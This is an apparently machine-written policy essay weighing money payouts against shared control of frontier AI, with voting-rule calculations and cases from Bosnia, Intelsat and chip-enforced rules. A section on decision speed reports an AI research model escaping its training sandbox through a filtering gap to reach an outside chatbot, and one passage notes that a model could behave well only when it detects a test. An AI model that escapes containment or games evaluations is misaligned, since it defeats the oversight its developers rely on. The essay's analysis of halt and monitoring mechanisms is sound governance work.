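# Does sharing control of frontier AI carry safety and proliferation risks that payouts avoid?

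## The bargain with a losing rival, and the ways to pay for it

Frontier AI means the most capable artificial intelligence systems at a given time, including those their developers have not released. Companies in the United States and China build most of it, and both the companies and their governments compete to stay ahead. Some AI governance researchers have suggested that the leader in this race could compensate a rival for slowing down or stopping. The leader could offer money, or it could share control by giving the rival a say over the leader's AI, the use of it, or a copy of it. The argument against sharing control is that it carries three risks that money avoids: a partner with a veto can delay an urgent safety decision, shared technology spreads, and each additional partner is another party that could break the deal.

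Developers train and run AI on compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Training produces the weights, which are the numbers that make up the finished model. Weights are stored in a file, so they are easier to copy and conceal than compute, which is bulky and expensive. Anyone who copies the file and has enough compute can run the model without the developer, who cannot take the copy back.

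### Why a rival might agree to stop

In most industries, a firm can survive in second place by copying the winner's product, licensing the patents or waiting for the next generation. AI that improves itself may be different. AI systems can do AI research, and better systems do more of it, faster. The developer with the best system therefore gets its next one sooner, and that system is an even better researcher. The rival's research also speeds up, but by less, because its system is weaker. An early lead of a few months could therefore widen, where an ordinary lead would shrink. It might end in a decisive advantage, a lead so large that the leader can ignore every other party. One example would be a defence good enough to make nuclear retaliation pointless.

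It is uncertain whether the loop would run like that. Scarce chips or slow experiments could hold the leader back, and a rival can steal advances it cannot make itself. But a moderate chance of permanent inferiority is enough to change what a government will risk now.

A losing rival will risk safety, among other things. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour, securing the weights against theft, and stopping a training run after a worrying result all take time. If the leader is three months ahead and careful testing takes four, it loses its lead by testing carefully. The rival has even less reason to be careful, since care guarantees that it loses. Each side can see that the other is tempted to skip precautions, and has to assume that it will. In an extreme case, a rival that expects to lose for good might attack the leader's data centres while it still can.

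Compensation agreed in advance could ease this by making second place bearable. An example with invented numbers shows when such a deal benefits both sides. Suppose winning is worth 100, losing is worth nothing, and the rival has a one in five chance of winning. Racing also carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe that leaves nobody with anything. If both race, the rival can expect 0.9 × 0.2 × 100 = 18, and the leader 72. If the rival drops out, the leader can take its time, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 2%, which leaves an expected 98 to divide. Both sides then do better under any deal that gives the rival between 18 and 26. The extra 8 comes entirely from the lower risk of catastrophe. A rival that fears ending up with nothing would accept less than 18 if the payment were certain, which widens the range of deals that benefit both sides.

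The payment is not certain, though, because it would come due when nobody could force the leader to pay. If the rival thinks the leader is only 50% likely to keep its promise, it will ask for a promise worth 36. A leader that meant to keep that promise would be left with 62 and would do better to race. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and cannot credibly promise not to. Much of the interest in sharing control comes from the hope that a rival with some actual control would have less need to trust the leader.

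### Two ways of sorting the payments

Michel Justen, who has studied what the US government could offer other states in exchange for cooperation on AI, distinguishes benefit-sharing from power-sharing. Benefit-sharing passes on gains from AI without significantly altering the balance of power between giver and recipient, while power-sharing strengthens the recipient enough to alter it. Monetary aid and monitored access to a model normally count as benefit-sharing. Justen's examples of power-sharing are model weights, offensive military technology and veto authority over key decisions on developing and deploying frontier AI. He calls the line between the two blurry. The distinction depends on a transfer's effect, and the same transfer can have a small effect on one recipient and a large one on another. He also thinks that benefits alone may not be enough if the leader asks for something as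 large as the rival giving up its own advanced AI programme.

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the research institute GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), sort by what changes hands. They distinguish three approaches:

- sharing the resources that go into AI, such as compute, data, technical talent and information about training methods;
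- sharing access to finished systems, through applications, programming interfaces or open-source models;
- sharing financial proceeds, such as a portion of company profits or tax revenue, or equity in AI companies.

Dennis and colleagues are mainly concerned with low- and middle-income countries, and two of the three motives they discuss, inclusive growth and technological self-determination, have little to do with buying off a near-equal. The third motive is geopolitical, and it includes easing competitive racing among the benefits a leading state might hope to gain. They also list several problems. Sharing may be unnecessary if markets spread the benefits anyway, or unworkable because the parties' interests conflict. Leading states may refuse to part with anything valuable, or may use what they share to coerce the recipient. Sharing may also increase risk, either by widening access to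 systems with dangerous capabilities or by intensifying the competition. So they allow that the same policy could ease a race or make it worse, depending on what the leader shares and with whom.

The GovAI categories follow the order of production, from inputs through systems to profits. That order suits development policy, but it doesn't sort arrangements by how much control they give away. Open-source models count as access, even though recipients hold the weights and can do what they like with them. Ordinary shares carry votes, but the categories treat equity as proceeds. The three approaches also leave out a right to take part in the leader's decisions, which may be what a nervous rival wants most, although the report separately recommends giving poorer countries a place in AI governance.

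A comparison of money with control works better if a payout is defined as compensation in money or in a financial claim, such as non-voting shares, that gives the rival no say over the AI and no access to it. Control-sharing then means giving the rival decision rights over frontier AI, access to it, or possession of it.

### Decision rights, access and possession

Decision rights vary in strength. A right to consultation lets a rival hear of a decision beforehand and object, but the leader may still go ahead. The strength of a vote depends on the voting rule. Where several states build AI together, as in the coalition project that the philosopher William MacAskill has proposed, a member can be outvoted. Between two parties who must agree, a vote amounts to a veto, which is the right of one party to block a decision that others want. A halt right lets one party stop training or use immediately,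 without the others' consent.

Vetoes and halt rights both let one party say no, but they have opposite effects on something that is already running. A veto protects the status quo. If the leader proposes to withdraw a dangerous model that is in use, a rival with a veto over the withdrawal can keep it in use, whereas a halt right would only let the rival switch it off.

Access means using frontier AI on terms that the leader can still enforce. The rival may send requests to a model through an interface while the weights stay on the leader's machines, or it may rent compute in the leader's data centres. In both cases the leader can watch what the rival does, slow it down and cut it off. Possession means the rival holds something that the leader can no longer control in these ways. A rival with the weights can run the model, strip out its safeguards and pass it on. Know-how, meaning the methods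 and tacit skill of training such models, also counts as possession, because engineers do not forget a technique when an agreement lapses. Chips count as possession once the leader ships them abroad.

| What the rival receives | What it can do | Whether the leader can take it back | Risk that comes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Object before a decision | Yes | A short delay at most |
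| Vote | Sway a decision with others | Only by breaking the deal | Delay, if the rule demands near-unanimity |
| Veto | Block a decision | Only by breaking the deal | Delay |
| Halt right | Stop training or use | Depends on who controls the mechanism | Loss of useful work, including safety work that needs the AI |
| Use through an interface | Put the model to work | Yes, at once | Some spread of capability |
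| Compute | Train or run its own models | Yes, unless the chips have left | Spread, and a quicker route to a rival system |
| Weights | Run, alter and pass on the model | No | Full spread of that model's capability |
| Know-how | Build its own models | No | Lasting spread of the ability to build |

The table places proliferation, the spread of dangerous capability to more states, groups or people, almost wholly under access and possession, and delay under decision rights. Defection, which means breaking the agreement openly or secretly to gain an advantage, has no row of its own. It depends on how many parties there are and what each already has. A useful measure is breakout time, which is how long a defecting party needs to reach a dangerous capability of its own. A rival that had only a vote starts from wherever its own programme stood when it left, while a rival with the leader's weights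 and enough compute has a breakout time close to zero.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Against that list, the agreements between the two main AI powers are modest. The two governments held talks on AI in September 2026, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). After President Xi visited Washington that month, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a further exchange of views in the autumn, in nearly identical statements quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*). An Associated Press report, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), also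 found no major breakthroughs, though analysts in the report valued the working-level contacts as a way to keep problems from escalating.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the aims on 10 November, saying he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*,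 2026). Neither government has explained how the pledge will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). A fourth meeting is due in Miami in mid-December.

An incident channel is weaker than consultation because learning of an accident doesn't give a government the right to be heard before the next risky decision. Exchanging test methods transfers know-how, but it probably helps safety more than capability. The announced terms include no payment for slowing down, no vote, no right to call a halt and no transfer of model weights.

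China does get something of substance in chips, but its access is shrinking. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, which AsiaOne describes as second-tier, remained the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules further, including for overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent also said that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s, which he attributed to China's effort to build its own chip industry. He speaks for one side of the dispute, but if he is right, a rival may decline access that leaves it dependent on the leader. The leader would then have to offer something harder to withdraw.

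### Three cases on the line between money and control

Suppose the leader irrevocably signs over a tenth of all its future AI revenue. The rival gets no say over the leader's AI and no access to it, so this is a payout. But if AI comes to produce a large part of the world's income, that share would pay for a very large army or a second AI programme. By Justen's test, the deal would then be power-sharing, and he says that very lucrative, irrevocable financial benefits start to look like that.

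The two classifications are compatible because one concerns the rights the rival has received and the other concerns how strong it has become. The case shows that a payout can spread capability even when it gives the rival no access. How much capability the money buys depends on what others will sell. While the leader and its allies keep the best chips off the market, the rival can turn cash into frontier AI only slowly and expensively. It can use the money much more effectively to pay researchers, or to build a domestic chip industry over ten years. Whether a payout avoids spreading capability therefore depends partly on export controls, which are separate from the payout.

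Shares that carry votes are an easier case because the dividend and the vote can be separated. The dividend is a payout and the vote is a decision right, and a company can issue shares that pay the dividend without the vote. How much control the votes give depends on the size of the stake. A holder of 2% can ask questions at the annual meeting. In many countries, some changes to a company's constitution need a majority of two-thirds or three-quarters, so a holder of slightly more than a third or a quarter, respectively, can block them. That veto covers corporate structure, and shareholders do not ordinarily vote on whether to stop a training run. A voting stake held by a rival government is therefore a form of control-sharing, but it is slow and indirect, and it would seldom affect an urgent safety decision unless the company's rules gave it a special role.

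The hardest case for a simple contrast between money and control is a stop switch held by a party without the model's weights. For example, the leader's chips might run a large training job only while they keep receiving signed permission from the rival. Engineers have proposed a secure chip component, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), that could do something like this by proving or enforcing how the chips' owner uses them. The rival could stop the leader's AI but could not run the model, copy it or learn how it works. This would give the rival a strong form of control without necessarily passing on any capability.

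A rival could threaten to use the stop switch in a dispute over tariffs, and if it had secretly kept its own programme running, it could catch up during a stoppage. A thief or saboteur who obtained the signing key could also shut down the leader's AI. These are risks of leverage and sabotage, so the objection that sharing control spreads dangerous technology does not by itself count against a stop switch.

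### The claim as an argument

With the terms in place, the claim that control is the more dangerous payment comes out as follows:

1. A rival with a veto delays safety decisions that cannot wait.
2. A rival with access to frontier AI, or possession of it, spreads dangerous capability.
3. Each additional partner in control is an additional party able to defect.
4. A payout does none of these things.
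5. The stability that the parties gain by sharing control does not make up for the difference.
6. Therefore a leader that wants to compensate a rival runs less risk by paying in money than by paying in control.

The argument looks valid if "control" means veto, access and possession together, but it does not apply to every form of shared control. The premise about delay concerns decision rights, while the premise about spreading capability concerns access and possession, and a deal can include either without the other. For example, a rival could hold a stop switch without receiving the weights, which avoids the proliferation risk, or use the model through a monitored interface without getting a veto, which avoids the risk of delay. To defend the general conclusion, one would need a separate argument that these parts cannot be kept apart in practice. That is possible, for instance because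 a rival with a say over a model soon demands to examine it closely, and soon gains know-how by doing so.

The premise about payouts is also a very strong claim. The perpetual tenth of revenue already casts doubt on it, as does the possibility that a rival paid to stop will restart in secret. A defender can retreat to the weaker claim that payouts carry much less of this risk, which may well be true. The argument then depends more on the premise about stability, because a gain in stability can more easily outweigh a smaller difference in risk.

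A little algebra makes that comparison exact. Call the risk of catastrophe R if the race goes on. Let r(m) be the risk while a money deal holds and r(c) the risk while a control deal holds, and let h(m) and h(c) be the chances that the rival accepts each deal and both sides keep it. If a failed deal simply returns everyone to the race, money is the safer payment when

h(m) × (R − r(m)) > h(c) × (R − r(c)).

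The earlier figures put the risk at 10% if the race continues and 2% if a money deal holds. Suppose critics of sharing control are right that it doubles the remaining risk, to 4%. If a money deal has a 50% chance of holding and a control deal has an 80% chance, the overall risk is 6% with money and 5.2% with control. In this example, sharing control is safer despite its added dangers because the money deal is more likely to fail, and the race continues if the rival refuses the payout or doesn't believe it will come.

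The assumption about failed deals favors control, however. When a control deal collapses, the rival may keep what it received, and the race that follows may be worse than the one before the deal. In this example, control loses its advantage once the risk after a collapse reaches 14% instead of 10%. The risk might well rise that high if the rival left with the leader's weights, since it would then be racing with the leader's own model. A rival that had only a vote would leave with no more capability than it brought.

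## Whether a veto delays urgent safety decisions

A veto protects the status quo, so the harm it does depends on what happens while the parties disagree. A quarrel between the two governments leaves the world with the models it already has if the leader needs the rival's consent to train a more powerful one, but it leaves flaws unfixed if the leader needs that consent to patch a model or tighten a shared rule.

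Negotiators can often change what happens when the parties disagree without changing who has to agree. One treaty might let the leader run a model until both parties sign an order to stop, so a disagreement would keep it running indefinitely. Another might let the leader run it for thirty days at a time and require both signatures for each renewal, so a disagreement would stop it within a month. We therefore learn very little about a deal's safety from knowing only that it "gives the rival a veto".

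As a rule of thumb, a veto favours caution when it can block going ahead and danger when it can block stopping. But going ahead is sometimes the safer choice. If criminals were using a stolen model to break into power grids, the leader might want to release a stronger model that finds and fixes the security holes, and a veto over that release would help the criminals. Stopping can also do harm, for example if hospitals have come to depend on the model. The rule therefore rests on a guess that stopping is safer in most emergencies with frontier AI. That seems reasonable while people can manage without the models for a few days, but less so as more of the economy runs on them.

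### How the number of signatures changes the errors

Even parties with the same aims make mistakes, and the voting rule affects which kind they make more often. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares an organisation where either of two people can approve a project with one where both must. If each person independently approves a given project with probability p, the first organisation accepts it with probability 2p − p² and the second with probability p². At p = 0.5, these probabilities are 75% and 25%. Where one approval is enough, more good projects go ahead, and so do more bad ones. Which organisation does better depends on how many of the projects are bad and how much harm a bad one does.

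*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, 2016) describes a related problem, in which any member of a group can act alone, for example by publishing research on a dangerous virus. All the members want what is best for everyone, but each misjudges the action's value a little. The action goes ahead if just the most optimistic member thinks it worthwhile, so a larger group is more likely to do something that most of its members rightly oppose. The reverse applies when any one member can spoil a joint action, because the most pessimistic member then decides.

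If any one party can halt the AI, the curse leads to too many halts. If all must agree to a halt, it leads to too few. Take five parties who judge independently. When a halt is needed, each recognises this 90% of the time. When it is not needed, each calls for one anyway 5% of the time. If all five must agree, a needed halt happens with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. If any one can halt, it fails to happen only when all five miss the danger, which has a probability of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Needless halts then have a probability of 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Intermediate rules give intermediate results:

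| Parties that must call for a halt | Chance that a needed halt happens | Chance of a halt when none is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 23% |
| Any 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 2.3% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 99% | 0.1% |
| Any 4 of 5 | 92% | 0.003% |
| All 5 | 59% | about 1 in 3 million |

If a leader acting alone would make 90% of the needed halts, requiring four partners to agree first would raise the share it misses from 10% to about 40%. The objection to vetoes is therefore correct when every partner must approve a halt. But the same four partners would make the system safer if each could call a halt independently, because a needed halt would be missed only if all five failed to call it.

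The drawback is the 23% chance of a needless halt. Over ten occasions when no halt was needed, the parties would have a 92% chance of at least one. Whether that is too much depends on how harmful a missed halt would be. If one alarm in ten is real, letting any one party halt is better than the three-of-five rule only when a missed halt does more than about 240 times as much harm as a needless one. Most faults aren't that serious, but an AI escaping its developer's control could easily be, if a needless halt would lose only a week of training. Requiring a second party to support the halt is a good compromise, because it prevents about nine in ten of the needless halts and misses roughly one needed halt in two thousand.

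The table leaves out time, and requiring unanimity slows a decision even when everyone ends up agreeing. Suppose each of the five parties takes a day on average to decide, and its chance of finishing in the next hour stays the same however long it has already taken. The first party will then decide after about 5 hours on average, the third after 19, and the last after 55. Getting all five signatures therefore takes more than twice as long as the average party needs to decide.

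### Shared evidence and dishonest votes

In practice, the five parties would see mostly the same test results from mostly the same laboratories. Suppose that half of the time all five rely on one shared test and reach the same judgment, and the rest of the time they judge independently. Unanimity now produces 75% of the needed halts instead of 59%, because parties who see the same evidence tend to agree. The three-of-five rule does worse than before, producing 95% of the needed halts instead of 99%, while its rate of needless halts rises from 0.1% to 2.6%. If any one party can order a halt, the rule produces 95% of the needed halts, and its rate of needless halts is 14%.

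Extra partners therefore add little protection against problems they are all likely to miss. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could fool all five partners. A suspicious rival that runs its own tests may be better at catching this than several allies that read the leader's report, but the rival would need some access to the model to test it.

Conflicting interests are a bigger problem. Each week of a halt shrinks the leader's lead and benefits its rival. Competent developers already disagree about when to stop, and their answers tend to suit their own interests. OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, while Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevent the behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both could have been right, since each was judging its own models, but each would have had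 a commercial reason to reach the same view even if it had been wrong.

If one vote is enough to halt the AI, a single party that always votes to halt, whatever the evidence, keeps it from ever running, and if all five parties must agree, a single party that always refuses keeps it from ever being halted. The three-of-five rule is much less vulnerable to either kind of dishonesty. With one member who always votes to halt, it produces a needless halt 1.4% of the time, and with one who always refuses, it still makes 95% of the needed halts.

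A deal between one leader and one rival cannot use such a majority, so either both must agree to a halt or one is enough. If both are honest and have the same error rates as before, requiring both to agree produces 81% of the needed halts and a needless halt 0.25% of the time. Letting either act alone produces 99% of the needed halts and a needless halt nearly 10% of the time. A single dishonest party can ruin either arrangement, by refusing every halt under the first or constantly calling for one under the second. The main advantage of a wider coalition is that it can use a rule between these two, such as a majority vote.

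Even honest parties might vote against their own evidence. The political economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (1998) explained why for juries in *Convicting the Innocent*. Under unanimity, a party's vote changes the outcome only if the other four have all voted to halt. In the example, each of those votes is 18 times more likely if a halt is needed than if it isn't (0.9 divided by 0.05), so four independent votes to halt are about 105,000 times more likely. The fifth party's own reassuring test is only 9.5 times more likely if the AI is safe, so the party should ignore it and vote to halt. If several parties reason like this, their votes no longer reflect their own test results. Unanimity then produces more halts than the simple calculation predicts, including more needless ones.

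The same reasoning ought to restrain a party with the right to halt the AI from acting alone. If four others have examined the same AI and decided not to stop it, that is some evidence of a false alarm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend roughly this kind of deference. In an emergency, though, the others may be silent only because they haven't looked yet, so a party that treated ten minutes of silence as reassurance could wait too long.

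### Two keys in Bosnia

During the war in Bosnia, the United Nations and NATO each held a veto over NATO air strikes from 1993 to 1995. UN peacekeepers were protecting several towns that the Security Council had declared safe areas, and NATO supplied aircraft to support them. People called the arrangement the dual key because a UN official and a NATO commander both had to approve a strike. The UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, held the UN key at first, and in 1994 he delegated much of his authority to his special representative, Yasushi Akashi. The admiral who commanded NATO's forces in southern Europe held the other key.

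The UN had good reason to want a veto over NATO air strikes. Its peacekeepers were lightly armed and within reach of the Bosnian Serb army, so they were more exposed to retaliation than NATO's pilots. When NATO bombed Bosnian Serb ammunition depots in May 1995, Serb forces took hundreds of peacekeepers hostage.

Bosnian Serb forces attacked the safe area of Srebrenica on 6 July 1995. Over the next five days the Dutch battalion there asked for air support several times, and senior UN officers discouraged or rejected the requests. On the evening of 10 July the UN force commander, General Bernard Janvier, put off the decision until morning. The next day the Dutch waited for aircraft while headquarters disagreed about whether anyone had made a proper request. The planes, in the air since early morning, had to return to Italy to refuel. Janvier and Akashi approved the strikes at around midday,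 and the first bombs fell at about 2.40 p.m., too late to save the town. The UN called off further strikes after Serb forces threatened to kill their Dutch prisoners. In the following days Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys.

The veto here applied to a protective action, so the attack continued unless both keyholders agreed to act. Kofi Annan did not blame the second key alone for those deaths in *The Fall of Srebrenica* (1999), his report to the General Assembly as Secretary-General. Annan, who had run UN peacekeeping during the war, found that even the narrowest reading of the UN's mandate justified air support. The UN held back, he wrote, because it feared being drawn into the war against the Serbs, losing control of events once it turned its key, disrupting aid deliveries, and provoking reprisals against its troops. Governments had also sent too few soldiers.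 UN commanders had asked for about 34,000 more to deter attacks on the safe areas, but the Security Council had approved a "light option" of about 7,600.

Most of the refusals at Srebrenica came before any request reached NATO. If the UN alone had controlled the aircraft, it would probably have hesitated for the same reasons, although NATO alone might have acted sooner. Requests had to pass from the battalion through headquarters in Tuzla, Sarajevo and Zagreb, and an officer at each stage could stop them, so more people could refuse than the two keys suggest. A government with a veto over an AI decision could easily have as many layers of approval.

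Governments changed the arrangement within weeks. At a conference in London on 21 July, they agreed to answer an attack on Goražde, another safe area, with substantial air power. Boutros-Ghali then moved the UN key from Akashi to Janvier, a soldier. On 28 August a mortar shell killed dozens of people at a Sarajevo market. Janvier was away, so General Rupert Smith, the UN commander in Bosnia, turned the UN key. Admiral Leighton Smith turned NATO's, and a large bombing campaign began early on 30 August. Some of the remaining delay was deliberate, since the UN wanted its exposed troops out of Goražde first. The two organisations still needed each other's consent, but they acted faster because a military commander held the UN key, they had agreed in advance what would justify a strike, and fewer peacekeepers were at risk of being taken hostage.

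### How fast AI decisions have to be

The day and a half that was quick for Bosnia would be slow for some AI incidents. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in a closed training environment found a gap in the filtering of internet address look-ups and used it to contact an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff took about two and a half hours more to end the run by hand. US lawmakers were already pushing for AI kill switches, according to Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026).

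A mechanism that failed inside a single company delayed that shutdown, even though no rival had a veto over it, so sole control doesn't guarantee speed either. OpenAI has since built a central system to stop models across its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself goes down. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes other layers of defence, including closed test environments and close monitoring of the models that the company's staff use.

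The 35 seconds are counted from the decision, so they exclude the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. The alert and its acknowledgement took 18 minutes in September, so a working system could have stopped the model in under 19 minutes. If OpenAI had also needed a foreign government's consent, and the government had answered within an hour, the total would have been nearly 80 minutes. An hour is optimistic for a government that has to wake officials, find someone who understands the alert and decide whether to believe it. The objection to vetoes is right for this kind of decision, and faster diplomacy would not fix the problem.

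OpenAI's procedures already make stopping the default. Under rules it announced in August, monitoring tools must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run at once, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A rival could have a say in such a procedure without slowing the halt. For example, the run might continue only if both parties agreed that the alarm was false, so a disagreement would stop the run or keep it stopped.

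Decisions about restarting leave much more time. After the September escape, OpenAI suspended training, evaluations and the use of its most capable models with tools. It said it would resume after checking its fixes and testing them against further attacks, and would not continue training the model involved. By 24 October it had resumed frontier training, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival with a veto over the restart would have had days or weeks to examine the evidence. If the rival had taken another week, OpenAI would have lost a week's work, but the dangerous model would not have been running.

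OpenAI has also proposed a stricter default for itself and other developers. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI says it has not yet reached its aim of a full safety case, which is an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation. Such a document would give a foreign inspector something definite to approve or reject, but an obstructive inspector could keep asking for more evidence.

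A veto over restarting can also discourage the leader from stopping in the first place. Suppose a halt would normally last three days, but the rival can stretch it to three months. The leader's staff will then want to be much surer before they stop a run, and they may explain away the ambiguous alarms that most need attention. The leader may also define "halt" narrowly, so that a slowdown or a partial suspension does not count. A rival's veto over restarting therefore needs a time limit.

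### Intelsat's 60-day clock

In 1964, the founders of Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network, limited how far later members could dilute the American vote. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) examines Intelsat as a precedent for building advanced AI jointly. Members had votes in proportion to their expected use of the network, estimated from international telephone traffic, and the United States started with 60.1%. The founders capped the total for later members at 17%, so the American share could never fall below 50.5% and nothing could pass without American support.

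The other members could also block some decisions. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the US votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so the United States needed at least some European votes. For some of these decisions, on the budget, contracts, launches and the satellites themselves, the additional share needed fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. The United States could then go ahead with the support of Canada, Australia and Japan alone, so the European members, acting together, could delay such a decision for 60 days but could not block it permanently.

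Forethought reports that the members made most decisions unanimously. The thresholds could still have influenced those decisions, because each side knew what would happen on day 60. That gave the Europeans a reason to settle for less than they wanted and the Americans a reason to offer them something before then.

Sixty days is far too long for an AI emergency, since OpenAI paused, repaired its systems and resumed frontier training in less time. The same mechanism works equally well with a deadline of hours, as long as deadlock favours caution. Intelsat resolved deadlocks in favour of action, which made sense because an unlaunched satellite is useless. An AI deal could instead make it easier to tighten a rule as time passes, while leaving the requirement for loosening one unchanged. A restart might need both parties' consent for the first two weeks, and after that the consent of either the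 rival or an agreed panel of inspectors.

Intelsat was an easier case because its members were allies, and the Soviet Union, the actual rival, stayed outside and set up its own system. Intelsat also had third parties with votes of their own, which its falling threshold depended on. With only a leader and a rival, the leader can do as it likes once the veto's time limit expires, so the rival gains only a delay. A shorter time limit gives the rival less bargaining power, so the leader can expect less in return for granting the veto.

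### Rules that expire on the chip

Onni Aarne and James Petrie have worked out a similar scheme for rules that AI chips enforce themselves. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how several states could control the rules on chips fitted with a flexHEG, the proposed secure component that can prove or limit what a chip does. A rule might, for example, forbid the training of any model above a certain size unless it passes safety checks. In the basic version, the rules change as follows:

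1. The manufacturer builds into each chip the digital keys of a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs. The chip can then recognise their signatures.
2. The chip accepts new rules only if every approver has signed them.
3. Each set of rules has an expiry date, perhaps three months away, which the chip tracks with its own clock.
4. If the owner installs no valid update before that date, the chip locks down.
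5. If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, a majority of them can extend the life of the current ones.

The second step gives every approver a veto, which protects each state from rules the others might write against it but is a serious drawback when the parties need a tighter rule. Aarne and Petrie point out that the most risk-tolerant approver effectively sets the standard, because a restriction passes only when even that approver thinks the danger justifies it. A larger group is likely to include someone more tolerant of risk, and it will take longer to agree.

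The expiry date prevents an approver from keeping an old rule in force forever by blocking a tighter one, because the refusal eventually stops everyone's chips, including the approver's own. But any approver could then refuse to sign anything until the others made concessions. The fifth step is meant to prevent this by letting a majority keep the chips running without the holdout.

It isn't obvious how large that majority should be. If an extension needs too many signatures, a small group can again threaten to shut everything down. If it needs too few, Aarne and Petrie write, an approver could publicly sign a strict new rule and secretly sign an extension of the old one, then keep the old rule on chips in some of its data centres. Remote checks could show which rules each chip is running, but a government might claim that some chips had gone missing in transit. The signing devices could also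 block conflicting signatures, although the details still need research.

The most dangerous holdout would be a state that had secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips. It could refuse to sign any fix. The other approvers would then have to either extend rules that no longer bound that state or let their own chips lock down while its chips kept running. Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of such a disadvantage could make this kind of agreement unacceptable to many key states.

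Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting the veto instead of trying to weaken it. If no chip used for AI research could run without every approver's consent, frontier development would continue only while all the major states agreed to it. A refusal would be easier to accept if it halted this riskier work but spared most useful applications. Chips that run finished models, in hospitals or banks for example, could be exempt from the lockdown and fall back on a simpler permanent set of rules that allowed ordinary use but not the development of new models. Aarne and Petrie expect such fallback rules to be very hard to build into early versions of the technology, and they doubt that major states would accept an indefinite ban on their own frontier research.

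Expiry dates are also too slow for emergencies. If a majority wants to close a dangerous gap and one approver refuses, the majority can decline to extend the old rules, but it has to wait for them to lapse. If rules last three months and the gap is discovered at a random time, the average wait is about six and a half weeks. One-month rules would cut the wait to about two weeks, but the approvers would risk a deadlock and a general lockdown three times as often. A separate right to halt would have to cover the hours after a discovery.

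The scheme works differently when the leader and the rival are the only approvers, because a majority of two is both of them. If an extension needs both signatures, either party can shut down every chip by not signing. If it needs only one, either party can keep an unsafe rule in force indefinitely. To avoid both dangers, they would need a third approver that neither controls.

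## How shared weights, compute and know-how spread dangerous capability

When a rival has access to the leader's AI or possesses a copy, whatever makes the AI useful to the rival can also reach people the leader never meant to help. A veto is different because a rival can hold one without learning anything about how the AI works.

The harm depends on who ends up with the technology. A rival government gains an advantage only if its AI is good compared with the leader's, so a two-year-old model is worth little to it. The comparison hardly matters to a terrorist group, because a model that can help make a dangerous virus can still do so after better models appear. A government with its own biologists and nuclear weapons needs that help much less than a small group does. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) notes that frontier developers and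 government AI institutes now treat a major terrorist attack using AI as a credible concern. The theft of a model from a careless partner could therefore do more damage than anything the partner does with it.

### Use through an interface

Access through an interface is the easiest kind to withdraw, because the leader can close the account. Until then, the rival can use the model to write software, analyse documents or help with AI research.

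After its account is closed, a rival can still train on the answers it has already collected. Training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor can do the same with somebody else's model and gain part of its capability without stealing anything from a data centre.

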